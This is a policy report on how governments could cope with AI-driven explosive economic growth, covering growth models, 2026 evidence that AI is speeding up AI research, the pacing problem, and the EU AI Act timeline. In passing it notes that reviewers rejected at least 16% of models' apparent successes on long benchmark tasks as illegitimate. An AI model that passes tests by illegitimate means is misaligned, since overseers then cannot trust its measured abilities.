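# Governing society through explosive technological growth: institutions, checks on power and the risk of lock-in

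## What explosive growth is and why it matters for government

Explosive growth means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The world economy has never grown that fast, but some researchers think it could, because they expect machines to take over most research and later most production, perhaps within a few decades and perhaps much sooner. If they are right, governments would have to deal with a century's worth of new technology in about ten years, with legislatures, courts and elections that still run at their present speed.

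In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the problem by imagining the last century at ten times its actual speed. The inventions, discoveries and conflicts of 1925 to 2025 all happen in the decade after 1925, including penicillin, the atomic bomb, the computer, the contraceptive pill, the internet, fascism and decolonisation. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb some 200 days later. The Second World War begins and ends within about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions in a single year. The Cuban missile crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

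Compressing a century of technological progress into a decade would make governing harder because people would not think and argue ten times faster too. If they did, only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing the same decade as a century that unfolds at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that people would govern fast progress badly unless they prepared, not that it is worse than slow progress. Their claim depends on a forecast that economists dispute.

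### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. The rate is easiest to grasp as a doubling time, which is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years for a yearly growth rate g.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Growth over ten years | Time to match a century of 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3-fold | 100 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold | 11 years |
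| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold | 4 years |

World output has lately grown at around 3% a year. At 30%, the economist's threshold for explosive growth, an economy would expand in about eleven years as much as it now does in a hundred. The phrase "a century in a decade" describes roughly the same speed, but it refers to inventions rather than output, and either could accelerate without the other.

In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes twenty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) sum to forty years, so the curve would reach infinity at year forty, which is impossible for a real economy. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind survey (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), observes that in finite systems frictions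 usually flatten such a curve into an S long before then. Governments would benefit most from knowing how high the curve will climb before it flattens, but nobody knows this.

History supports both kinds of curve, as Davidson (2021) shows in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation then named Open Philanthropy. In the richest countries, output per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over ten thousand years, however, growth has sped up greatly. By one reconstruction, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to that longer series, and the curve goes to infinity in 2047. Davidson does not offer this as a prediction. The ancient figures are poor, and he gives the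 recent ones more weight for the near future. But he concludes from the long record that 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration.

### How AI could speed growth up

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all economically relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a lower bar, requiring only that AGI outperform 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation in nearly every field. Alignment is making an AI system pursue the goals, or follow the rules, that its makers intend.

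In an ordinary economy, people invest part of what they produce in machines, which help them produce more. If nothing else changes, this growth slows, because once workers have as many machines as they can handle, another adds very little. A standard textbook formula is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K the stock of machines and other capital, L labour, A the level of technology, and α about one third. Doubling capital while labour and technology stay the same raises output by only 26%. Lasting growth in income per person has to come from better technology.

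If machines can do the work of people, an owner who needs more labour can buy it as robots or as chips that run AI. Labour then grows in step with capital (K), and the formula reduces to Y = A × K. Doubling the machines doubles output, which pays for more machines. If technology (A) stays fixed, output grows exponentially at a steady rate, possibly a high one. If some of the machines do research, growth becomes superexponential, because A rises too and each machine produces more than earlier ones did.

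Davidson finds a historical precedent for this. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth in the leading economies steadied. AI would restore the feedback loop, because more output would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. This account fits the data reasonably well, but so does a simpler one in which growth stayed near zero for millennia and jumped once, in the nineteenth century.

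MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing in early 2025, estimate how fast the AI research workforce could grow by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers of fixed quality grow at least 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which gives the ratio of 600 that they often cite. While AI contributes little to research, its growth rate hardly affects total research effort. The total takes off only when AI effort comes to rival human effort, which they expect within twenty years and possibly well within ten.

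Genewein and colleagues more cautiously estimate the growth of a related quantity, the effective computing power behind AI. Each year, better hardware multiplies it by 1.5, investment by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They leave open whether AI's abilities grow as fast as computing power or much more slowly. The 25-fold estimate is open to the same doubt, because it counts copies of AI systems. Even a million copies may not amount to a research community if the system cannot tell promising research questions from dull ones.

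Progress rises less than proportionally with research effort, for two reasons that economists have measured in many fields. Easy discoveries come first, so each further advance takes more effort, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. In a typical model the rate of progress is proportional to R^λ / A^β, where R is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, λ is below one because of duplication, and β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a model of this kind to estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, a little less than one doubling a year. In their conservative case, AI effort grows fivefold a year after it has caught up with human effort, a ten-million-fold increase over the decade. That is still a thousand times more than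 needed when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

With a margin that wide, no single wrong number would invalidate the argument, but an error in the model's structure could. The main dispute is over the model's assumption that thinking can make up for almost any shortage of other inputs.

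The word "explosion" covers three processes here. An intelligence explosion is very rapid improvement of AI once AI does most of the work of improving AI. It might run on software alone, with AI systems writing better algorithms for their successors, provided that each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. Otherwise, each generation would bring a smaller percentage gain than the last, and progress would slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance that the loop sustains itself at about even. A technology explosion is a large and lasting rise in the pace of discovery, quicker in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where human trials take time. An industrial explosion is very rapid growth of physical production once robots and AI replace the human labour that limits it, with factories making the robots that build more factories. It would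 start slowly, since people would have to build the first robots.

Of these, the industrial explosion is the most likely to show up in statistics as 30% growth. But the technology explosion alone could cause most of the difficulties for government. A state could face cheap new weapons or near-total surveillance while its output figures still looked ordinary.

### The economists' doubts

Benjamin Jones, an economist who has published on AI and growth, reviewed Davidson's report and judged 30% growth very unlikely. He first disputes the argument that another tenfold rise has a precedent because growth once went from 0.3% to 3%. That ratio depends entirely on which ancient growth rate one starts from, and for much of history the rate was close to zero. Growth once rose by about three percentage points, and nothing in the record resembles a rise of nearly thirty. Jones also points out that at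 30% growth, income per person would multiply about a thousandfold in some 25 years, whereas all of history up to now has raised American incomes to roughly a hundred times bare subsistence.

His deeper objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy shrinks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one machine, yet agriculture, once about half of output, now makes up a couple of per cent. The number of calculations that a dollar buys has risen by more than 30% a year for decades, but economic growth has not accelerated. Spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive, such as generating electricity, mining, crossing a city or mending a broken leg. If AI did nearly everything, growth would still be limited by the tasks it did not do. Self-driving cars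 remove the need for a driver, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town sooner. Research has bottlenecks too, since testing a theory may require a new particle collider, which takes years to build. People who own the old equipment or have the old skills will also use politics to protect them, as they already do at ordinary rates of change.

Davidson partly conceded the point about the ratio, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same grounds as Jones and would have been wrong. He also pointed out that if everyone consumed as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year, output per person would rise a hundredfold without any new kind of good. That is true, but supporting eight billion people at that level would take an enormous amount of building, which is one of the slow things on Jones's list. This second argument works only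 if robots can do the building, which assumes the industrial explosion.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have another answer to the bottleneck objection. They argue that overall technological progress is an average across fields, so there could be a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still, provided mathematics, computing and simulation moved fast enough. Where experiments are scarce, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and analysing the best ones. It is hard to say how much this would speed up research. If a project spends a third of its time waiting for experiments, instant thinking would make it at most three times as fast, unless the thinking also reduced the number of experiments needed. It plainly would in some fields, but not in a drug trial that must follow patients for five years.

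Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. Jones measures the value of output, which the essential goods that grow slowest hold back, while MacAskill and Moorhouse measure how much people or machines discover. Both could be right about a decade in which inventions arrived at ten times the old rate and output grew at 5% a year, and that decade would still be hard to govern.

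Most specialists who have forecast long-run growth have not expected it to become explosive. In the survey that Davidson found most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. He notes that the respondents rated their own expertise at only six out of ten, and that they were shown recent growth figures but nothing on AI or earlier growth. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and that stagnation is plausible too.

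Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection, that AI is a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this position, even AGI might have effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone, at a pace to which societies can adapt. If so, governments would face the ordinary difficulty of regulating new technology rather than the special problem of governing through explosive growth. People who study AI research at first hand are similarly divided. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in AI laboratories as the beginning of full automation, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

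### The evidence in late 2026

Since that workshop, outsiders and the laboratories have begun to measure whether AI speeds up AI research. The most direct attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had staff inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with other reasonable analyses giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80%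 of the current acceleration.

That evidence is substantial, but outsiders cannot check how the conclusion follows from it. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the ground that it could help competitors. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw the material.

Several forecasts now rely on this one assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, and that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", interprets METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due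 to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They name METR's report as their biggest single source, so their agreement with Cotra is not independent confirmation. The group has also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

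Google DeepMind's account of its own work was more restrained. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they appear to, because the newspaper explains recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and AI can do a good deal of that before the whole process becomes measurably faster. Still, a company's assessment of its own risks and an executive's interview are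 different kinds of evidence, and an outside audit like METR's at Anthropic would be stronger evidence than either.

Direct tests of research ability suggest that AI can partly automate research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen reports early results from an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI and answers "No". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but handle some parts of it better than others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research ability is also becoming harder to measure.

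All these findings concern the speed of AI research, mostly inside a few companies, and none measures national output or productivity. A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast as before has shown that an early step toward explosive growth may be possible. Explosive growth would still require faster discovery in other sciences, and then robots that can build things.

### The question for government

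Governments cannot wait for this dispute to end, because by the time output figures settled it, the years of fast growth would already have begun. The rest of this report therefore describes what growth this fast would mean for government if it happens.

Lukas Finnveden raised that question early, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (January 2024), a list of research projects. His example was a thirtyfold speed-up, roughly what a doubling of world output in one year would imply, which would bring a century's worth of new technologies in a few years. He first proposed examining whether physical experiments, regulatory hurdles or the mining of raw materials would prevent speed-ups of ten or a hundred times. His other proposals assumed that such speed-ups might be possible. He asked how states could keep very destructive weapons out of reach without watching everybody, how to stop a small group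 from using obedient AI systems to seize a government, and what happens to "one person, one vote" when anyone can copy a digital mind. He also suggested a worldwide speed limit, under which technology and the economy would advance no more than five times as fast as in 2023.

Finnveden worried that persuading people that explosive growth is coming might make some of them race to get there before their rivals, which would leave everyone less time to prepare. On balance, he still thought it better for the world to know what was coming.

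## Why laws and institutions fall behind fast change

Even at ordinary rates of growth, technology tends to change faster than the laws and norms that govern it. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, gives two reasons for it in a chapter of Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Lawmakers write rules as if the world won't change, and the bodies that could update those rules have become slower.

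American air pollution law illustrates the first reason. In 1990 Congress imposed graded requirements on states with too much ozone in their air, and tied the grades to the limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. But Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed both the number and the averaging method in 1997, the grades no longer fit the limit, and extensive litigation followed.

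As for the second reason, agencies now have to produce more analysis for each rule than they once did, partly so that the rule survives a court challenge. Marchant concedes that researchers dispute how much this has slowed agencies down, and he calls some of his examples anecdotal. His evidence that technology in general is accelerating is even weaker, since much of it is counts of journals, patents and transistors.

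### Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is easy to confuse with a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could steer it easily, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology, and it is "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that control is extremely difficult (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018).

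A slow parliament can fall behind a technology even when everyone foresaw its effects. Quicker procedures help with this pacing problem, but they don't resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would still not know which law to pass. That dilemma calls for earlier knowledge of a technology's effects or for technologies that stay easy to change. Explosive growth would probably worsen both problems, since a product could spread through the economy in months while some of its effects on health or politics still took years to appear.

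Since 1980, regulation has gone better than Collingridge expected. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, covers some forty years of regulation, mostly of environmental and safety risks. It finds that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators know what to measure. In aviation and nuclear power, where failures are harder to predict, engineers build in several layers of protection in advance. Elsewhere, regulators tend to start late and then catch up, as they did with car exhaust, which they limited only after millions of cars were on the road.

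The article counts this pattern as a success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds that regulators struggle most with unfamiliar causes of harm, harms that depend on how people react, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. Advanced AI arguably presents all three difficulties.

Catching up also gets harder as growth gets faster. Suppose regulators need ten years to control a polluting industry. If the industry grows by 3% a year, it will be about a third larger when the controls take effect. At 30% a year, it will be about fourteen times as large, and it will have many more workers, customers and investors who oppose the controls.

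### Why uneven acceleration does the damage

Institutions fall further behind when technology speeds up more than they do. Suppose technology changes by an amount r each year and an institution takes D years to respond. By the time it responds, r × D of change has built up. If technology alone speeds up tenfold, this becomes 10r × D, and the institution has ten times as much to deal with at once. If everything speeds up tenfold, including the institution's response, the amount is 10r × D/10, which is the same as before, so the institution is no worse off.

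Both thought experiments in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* make r × D ten times larger. One speeds up events, compressing the Cuban missile crisis into 31 hours. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of it, and the leaders on both sides get perhaps one night's sleep. The other slows people down, over a century of 100-minute days, which shows more clearly that human time is the scarce resource.

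Neither picture is a forecast, because rapid discovery would shorten only the parts of a real crisis whose pace depends on software or new machines. Ships carried the Soviet missiles to Cuba, for example, and faster research does not make ships cross the Atlantic ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI advisers to help leaders considerably, though they think human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions.

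If technology advanced ten times faster, a four-year term of office would span what is now forty years of technological change. A president who took office in 1925 would hand over a country with the technology of 1965, including nuclear missiles, satellites, computers and the contraceptive pill. Voters would have had no presidential election in between to judge how the government was handling any of them.

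### Where the time goes

Before a government can respond to a new technology, someone has to notice its effects. AI could monitor far more data than officials can, but it cannot make a slow-growing cancer appear sooner. Legislatures also tend to overlook problems that experts have long known about. Marchant writes that they often act only after a disaster has made an issue a priority.

AI could probably shorten the work of understanding the problem more than any other step, since much of it is reading, modelling and comparing options. Officials would still have to understand the result well enough to defend it, or else accept it on trust.

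Reaching agreement depends on human time more than any other step. People with opposed interests have to find out what they want, bargain, and persuade those they represent. Marchant notes that legislators sometimes leave a statute alone for years after they all accept that it is out of date, because they cannot agree on a replacement. Taking an agreed text through hearings, readings and votes depends instead on timetables, which people could change.

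Enforcement also takes time, because agencies must hire staff, companies must change their products, and courts must hear both sides. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on things Microsoft had done six years earlier, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". If technology advanced ten times as fast, the same delay would span as much change as sixty years does now.

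Correcting errors can take the longest, since people have to see how a law works and then repeat the earlier steps. In 1958, in the Delaney Clause, Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. At the time, scientists thought carcinogens were rare. They soon learned that perhaps half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of such substances. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts repeatedly held that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

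AI could shorten some of these steps to almost nothing, and laws could still fall behind. Suppose a law takes five years, two of which go into analysis and drafting that AI could do overnight. The other three years of bargaining, procedure and preparation would remain. If technology advanced ten times faster, those three years would bring as much change as thirty years did before.

### The European Union's AI Act

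The European Union's AI Act shows how long a law can take to come into effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began a year later, and powers to enforce those duties began in August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education, policing and migration will apply from December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

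| Stage of the act | Dates | OpenAI models released or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | April 2021 to August 2024 | GPT-3.5, ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| In force, before the duties for general-purpose models | August 2024 to August 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 |
| Those duties apply, without powers to enforce them | August 2025 to August 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Enforcement powers, before the first high-risk duties | August 2026 to December 2027 | GPT-6 (in ChatGPT by November 2026) |

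OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, during the negotiations, and stopped offering it to software developers in October 2026. The model was thus released and retired after the proposal but before the first high-risk duties took effect.

Measures of ability are a better guide than version numbers, which are partly marketing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. That time was about nine seconds for GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model when the Commission made its proposal. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, it was about twelve hours on a later version of the test, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Scores on the longest tasks are somewhat inflated, since reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on those tasks as illegitimate.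 Metavert gives the recent doubling time as 129 days. If that pace continued, task length would rise about fourteenfold during the EU's sixteen-month postponement of its first high-risk duties.

The EU AI Act's first duties for high-risk AI systems will take effect about eighty months after the law was proposed, and passing the law took only half of that time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes many of the later delays. A code of practice due in May 2025 came out in July, guidance on serious incidents missed its deadline, and several member states appointed supervisors late. Companies also lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk deadlines. Parliament and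 the member states took about nine months to enact the change, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers swift.

The same amendment shows that legislators can correct a narrow gap quickly. In May 2026 a Commission review found that the act might not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. A ban on such systems began to apply on 2 December.

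Part of the timetable was meant to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and a law that sets duties according to how a model is used does not need rewriting for each new one. But if change came ten times faster, eighty months would bring as much change as 67 years do now.

### Does rapid growth unsettle politics?

A government could survive for a long time with outdated regulations, but some mid-century scholars feared that fast growth would bring governments down. Olson's *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) challenged the belief, common among American officials of the time, that growth makes countries stable and peaceful.

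The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) sets out Olson's reasoning. Fast growth weakens families, castes and guilds, and draws people into cities, where agitation is easier. It creates newly rich people without political power, alongside declining groups who still hold it. It can also make most people poorer. If four of five households that each earn 10 drop to 8 and the fifth rises to 28, average income grows by 20% while the typical household loses 20%. Olson cited Russia before its revolution, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia.

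He collected cases that fitted his argument, but one of them, Czechoslovakia in the 1950s, did not fit. He treated the Communist vote there as a sign of discontent, although the regime controlled the elections. He also wrote that it would be "absurd" to explain instability by growth alone.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that schools, cities and mass media bring new groups into politics, and that coups and revolts follow if parties, legislatures and civil services do not develop fast enough to handle those groups' demands. His argument is close to the pacing problem because both concern institutions that adapt more slowly than society changes.

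Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tested Olson's claim that rapid growth destabilises regimes on nearly 4,000 country-years after 1950. In any given year, 5.2% of democracies with falling incomes collapsed, compared with 1.6% of those with rising incomes. Among the growing democracies, 1.3% of those that grew by more than 5% collapsed each year, compared with 1.7% of the slower ones. This last difference rests on about five collapses against fifteen, so it does not prove that fast growth protects democracy, but it gives no support to Olson. Dictatorships also fell less often when their economies grew. Przeworski and Limongi call Olson's hypothesis "simply false" and blame economic crises instead. A later review of the literature in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* also found less support for Olson than for the view that growth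 helps democracies last.

Research on unrest short of collapse gives more support to the two older writers. *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* finds that the risk of instability generally rises with income up to a certain level, then falls. Ustyuzhanin, Fain and Korotayev (2026), in *Economic development and revolutions*, find the same pattern for unarmed revolutions, and suggest that development gives protesters more resources before it makes the state too strong to challenge. Both results concern how rich a country is, not how fast it is growing. On growth, Korotaev and Zhdanov (2023), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Economic Factors of Revolutionary Destabilization*, conclude from earlier studies that either a slump or an upswing can set off unarmed uprisings, while armed ones are associated with poverty and economic decline.

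East Asia is the hardest case for Olson's argument. By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, income per person in Singapore rose from $1,845 in 1965 to $11,698 in 1990, or 7.7% a year. South Korea's rose by 6.8% a year between 1961 and 1987. Populations were growing too, so total output rose by close to 10% a year in the fastest periods. South Korea and Taiwan later became democracies and Singapore kept its regime, but none of the three states collapsed. Japan and West Germany also grew very fast after 1945 and became more stable. The American Interest attributes their stability to clear rules, which the Allies had largely imposed, and that explanation fits Huntington's argument better than Olson's.

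These countries show that a government can withstand growth two or three times the world's usual rate. They are a poor guide to 30% growth, which doubles an economy almost three times as often as 10% growth does. They were also catching up, so their officials could import factories, safety codes and company law that already worked elsewhere. A world growing explosively at the frontier of technology would have nobody to copy. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore also did most of this growing under authoritarian rule, so they are weak evidence about how elected governments would cope.

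### Slow on purpose

Many institutional delays are intentional. Judges follow precedent so people can rely on the law, and Marchant describes the system as a deliberate "conservative brake on rapid change". Second chambers, comment periods and special majorities give people who would lose from a measure time to learn of it and organise against it. Without that time, a hurried majority could strip a minority of its rights before anyone had defended them. Delay also allows more evidence to come in. A RAND Corporation analysis that Marchant quotes warned that governments that respond faster risk "ill-considered actions", while those that do not will matter less.

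This is a good argument against running every procedure ten times as fast. In a period of explosive growth, a year of consultation would span ten years' worth of technological change, but a mistaken law could also become entrenched sooner, so catching the mistake would matter more. The argument is a much weaker defence of delay in which nobody is checking anything. Courts protected a real safeguard, Congress's authority, when they refused to let agencies rewrite the Delaney Clause, but Congress's failure to act for decades after the science had changed protected nobody's rights.

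Slow lawmaking protects minorities best when the state is the main threat to them, but it leaves them exposed when the threat comes from technology that private companies are already using. The EU's postponement gave developers of high-risk AI sixteen more months to prepare, so job applicants and migrants whose cases these systems help decide will wait that much longer for protection.

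## Making institutions decide faster

Some government delays protect nobody, and a state that expected explosive growth would want to remove them. How much time it could save depends mostly on the steps that stay slow.

Suppose a new regulation takes 1,000 days. Officials spend 900 of them on research, drafting and reading comments, and the other 100 go to hearings and votes that nobody can hurry. If AI does the officials' share 20 times faster, that share shrinks to 45 days and the whole process to 145, about 7 times faster than before. In general, when a share p of the work runs s times faster, the whole runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

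Even instant research and drafting would raise the gain only to tenfold, because the hearings and votes would still take 100 days. Cutting those to 50 days without improving the AI would help slightly more, bringing the total down to 95 days. And if technology were changing ten times as fast, a government that had sped up only sevenfold would still fall further behind.

### AI inside government

Britain has run some of the largest trials of AI in government offices. From late 2024, about 20,000 officials in 12 departments used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts emails, searches files and summarises meetings. *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, published by the UK government, reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day by their own estimate, but the trial had no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation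 of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. After adjusting for job, grade and keenness on AI, it estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day, or about 4% of a working day. That estimate also relies on self-reports, and the licences had gone to volunteers and people their colleagues nominated.

Programmers saved more time, with more than 1,000 technical staff saving almost an hour a day by using coding assistants, according to the UK government's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year*. However, Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* reports a warning that they may have overestimated the savings. They used only 15% of the AI's code without editing it (Greenberg, *UK Gov AI Trial*). The gains look smaller across the civil service, where a quarter of survey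 respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*).

The assistants in the Copilot and coding trials were far weaker than the AI agents of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what AI could now do in a ministry. The trials also measured minutes saved on tasks rather than how much sooner a department reaches a decision. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions often spent the saved time on other work, such as planning or supporting senior leaders, which may be a good use of it but does not speed up any particular decision.

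Institutions can lose the benefit of fast analysis if they are slow to act on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field test of a model that looked for fraudulent firms for a tax department. The model identified them correctly, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results, and its follow-up was late and inconsistent.

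Lawmakers have begun to use AI as well. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to have AI draft and revise laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. An appointed government can act on a draft almost at once, but an elected parliament has to bargain over it first, so a quicker draft mostly lets the bargaining start sooner.

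In courts, AI can summarise evidence and find precedents, but it also makes lawsuits cheaper to bring. Judges have already received filings that cite cases an AI invented. If claims multiply faster than judges can hear them, litigants may wait longer.

In early 2025, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the strongest AI models, though the public could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends changing the rules that limit their access, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies and training staff in advance, because a delay of a few months could matter a great deal when change is rapid.

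### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also bargain in advance by passing a rule that takes effect only when a measurable event occurs. American stock exchanges already have rules like this. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day normally triggers an automatic 15-minute halt in trading, as it did four times in March 2020.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreed signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, since each step towards one may look too small to cause alarm. The signal would be that AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They do not propose it as a law, though a legislature could attach legal duties to it. They also suggest "if... then" agreements, such as limits on claiming resources in space that would apply once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. Finnveden's list of projects for Forethought includes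 a constitutional convention that governments would call when AI reached a set level of ability. About 1,000 people would take part, and the first round would last a year, which would be a long time at the thirtyfold speed-up in his example.

It is much harder to establish how much of the research AI does than to look up a share index. "Half the labour" could mean half the hours people used to work, half the kinds of task, or half the value of the results. These measures would diverge, because once AI makes a task nearly free, researchers do far more of it. The companies also hold the data and have an interest in the answer. Cotra's argument that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration already raises this problem. A legal trigger would need inspectors with access to the laboratories and a fallback, such as a date on which the rule applies if the inspectors cannot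 agree.

The rule may also go out of date before its trigger is reached, as the American ozone rules did. Triggers are therefore safest for steps that would make sense in almost any future, such as opening laboratories to inspection, releasing money for new staff or recalling parliament.

### Delegation with an expiry date

When legislators cannot foresee the right rule, they can let an agency write it and set a date on which the agency's power ends. The agency can then revise its rules in weeks, and its power lapses unless the legislature renews it. Congress did something similar in October 2008, when it let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue banks. That power ended two years later, and the Treasury could not extend it further.

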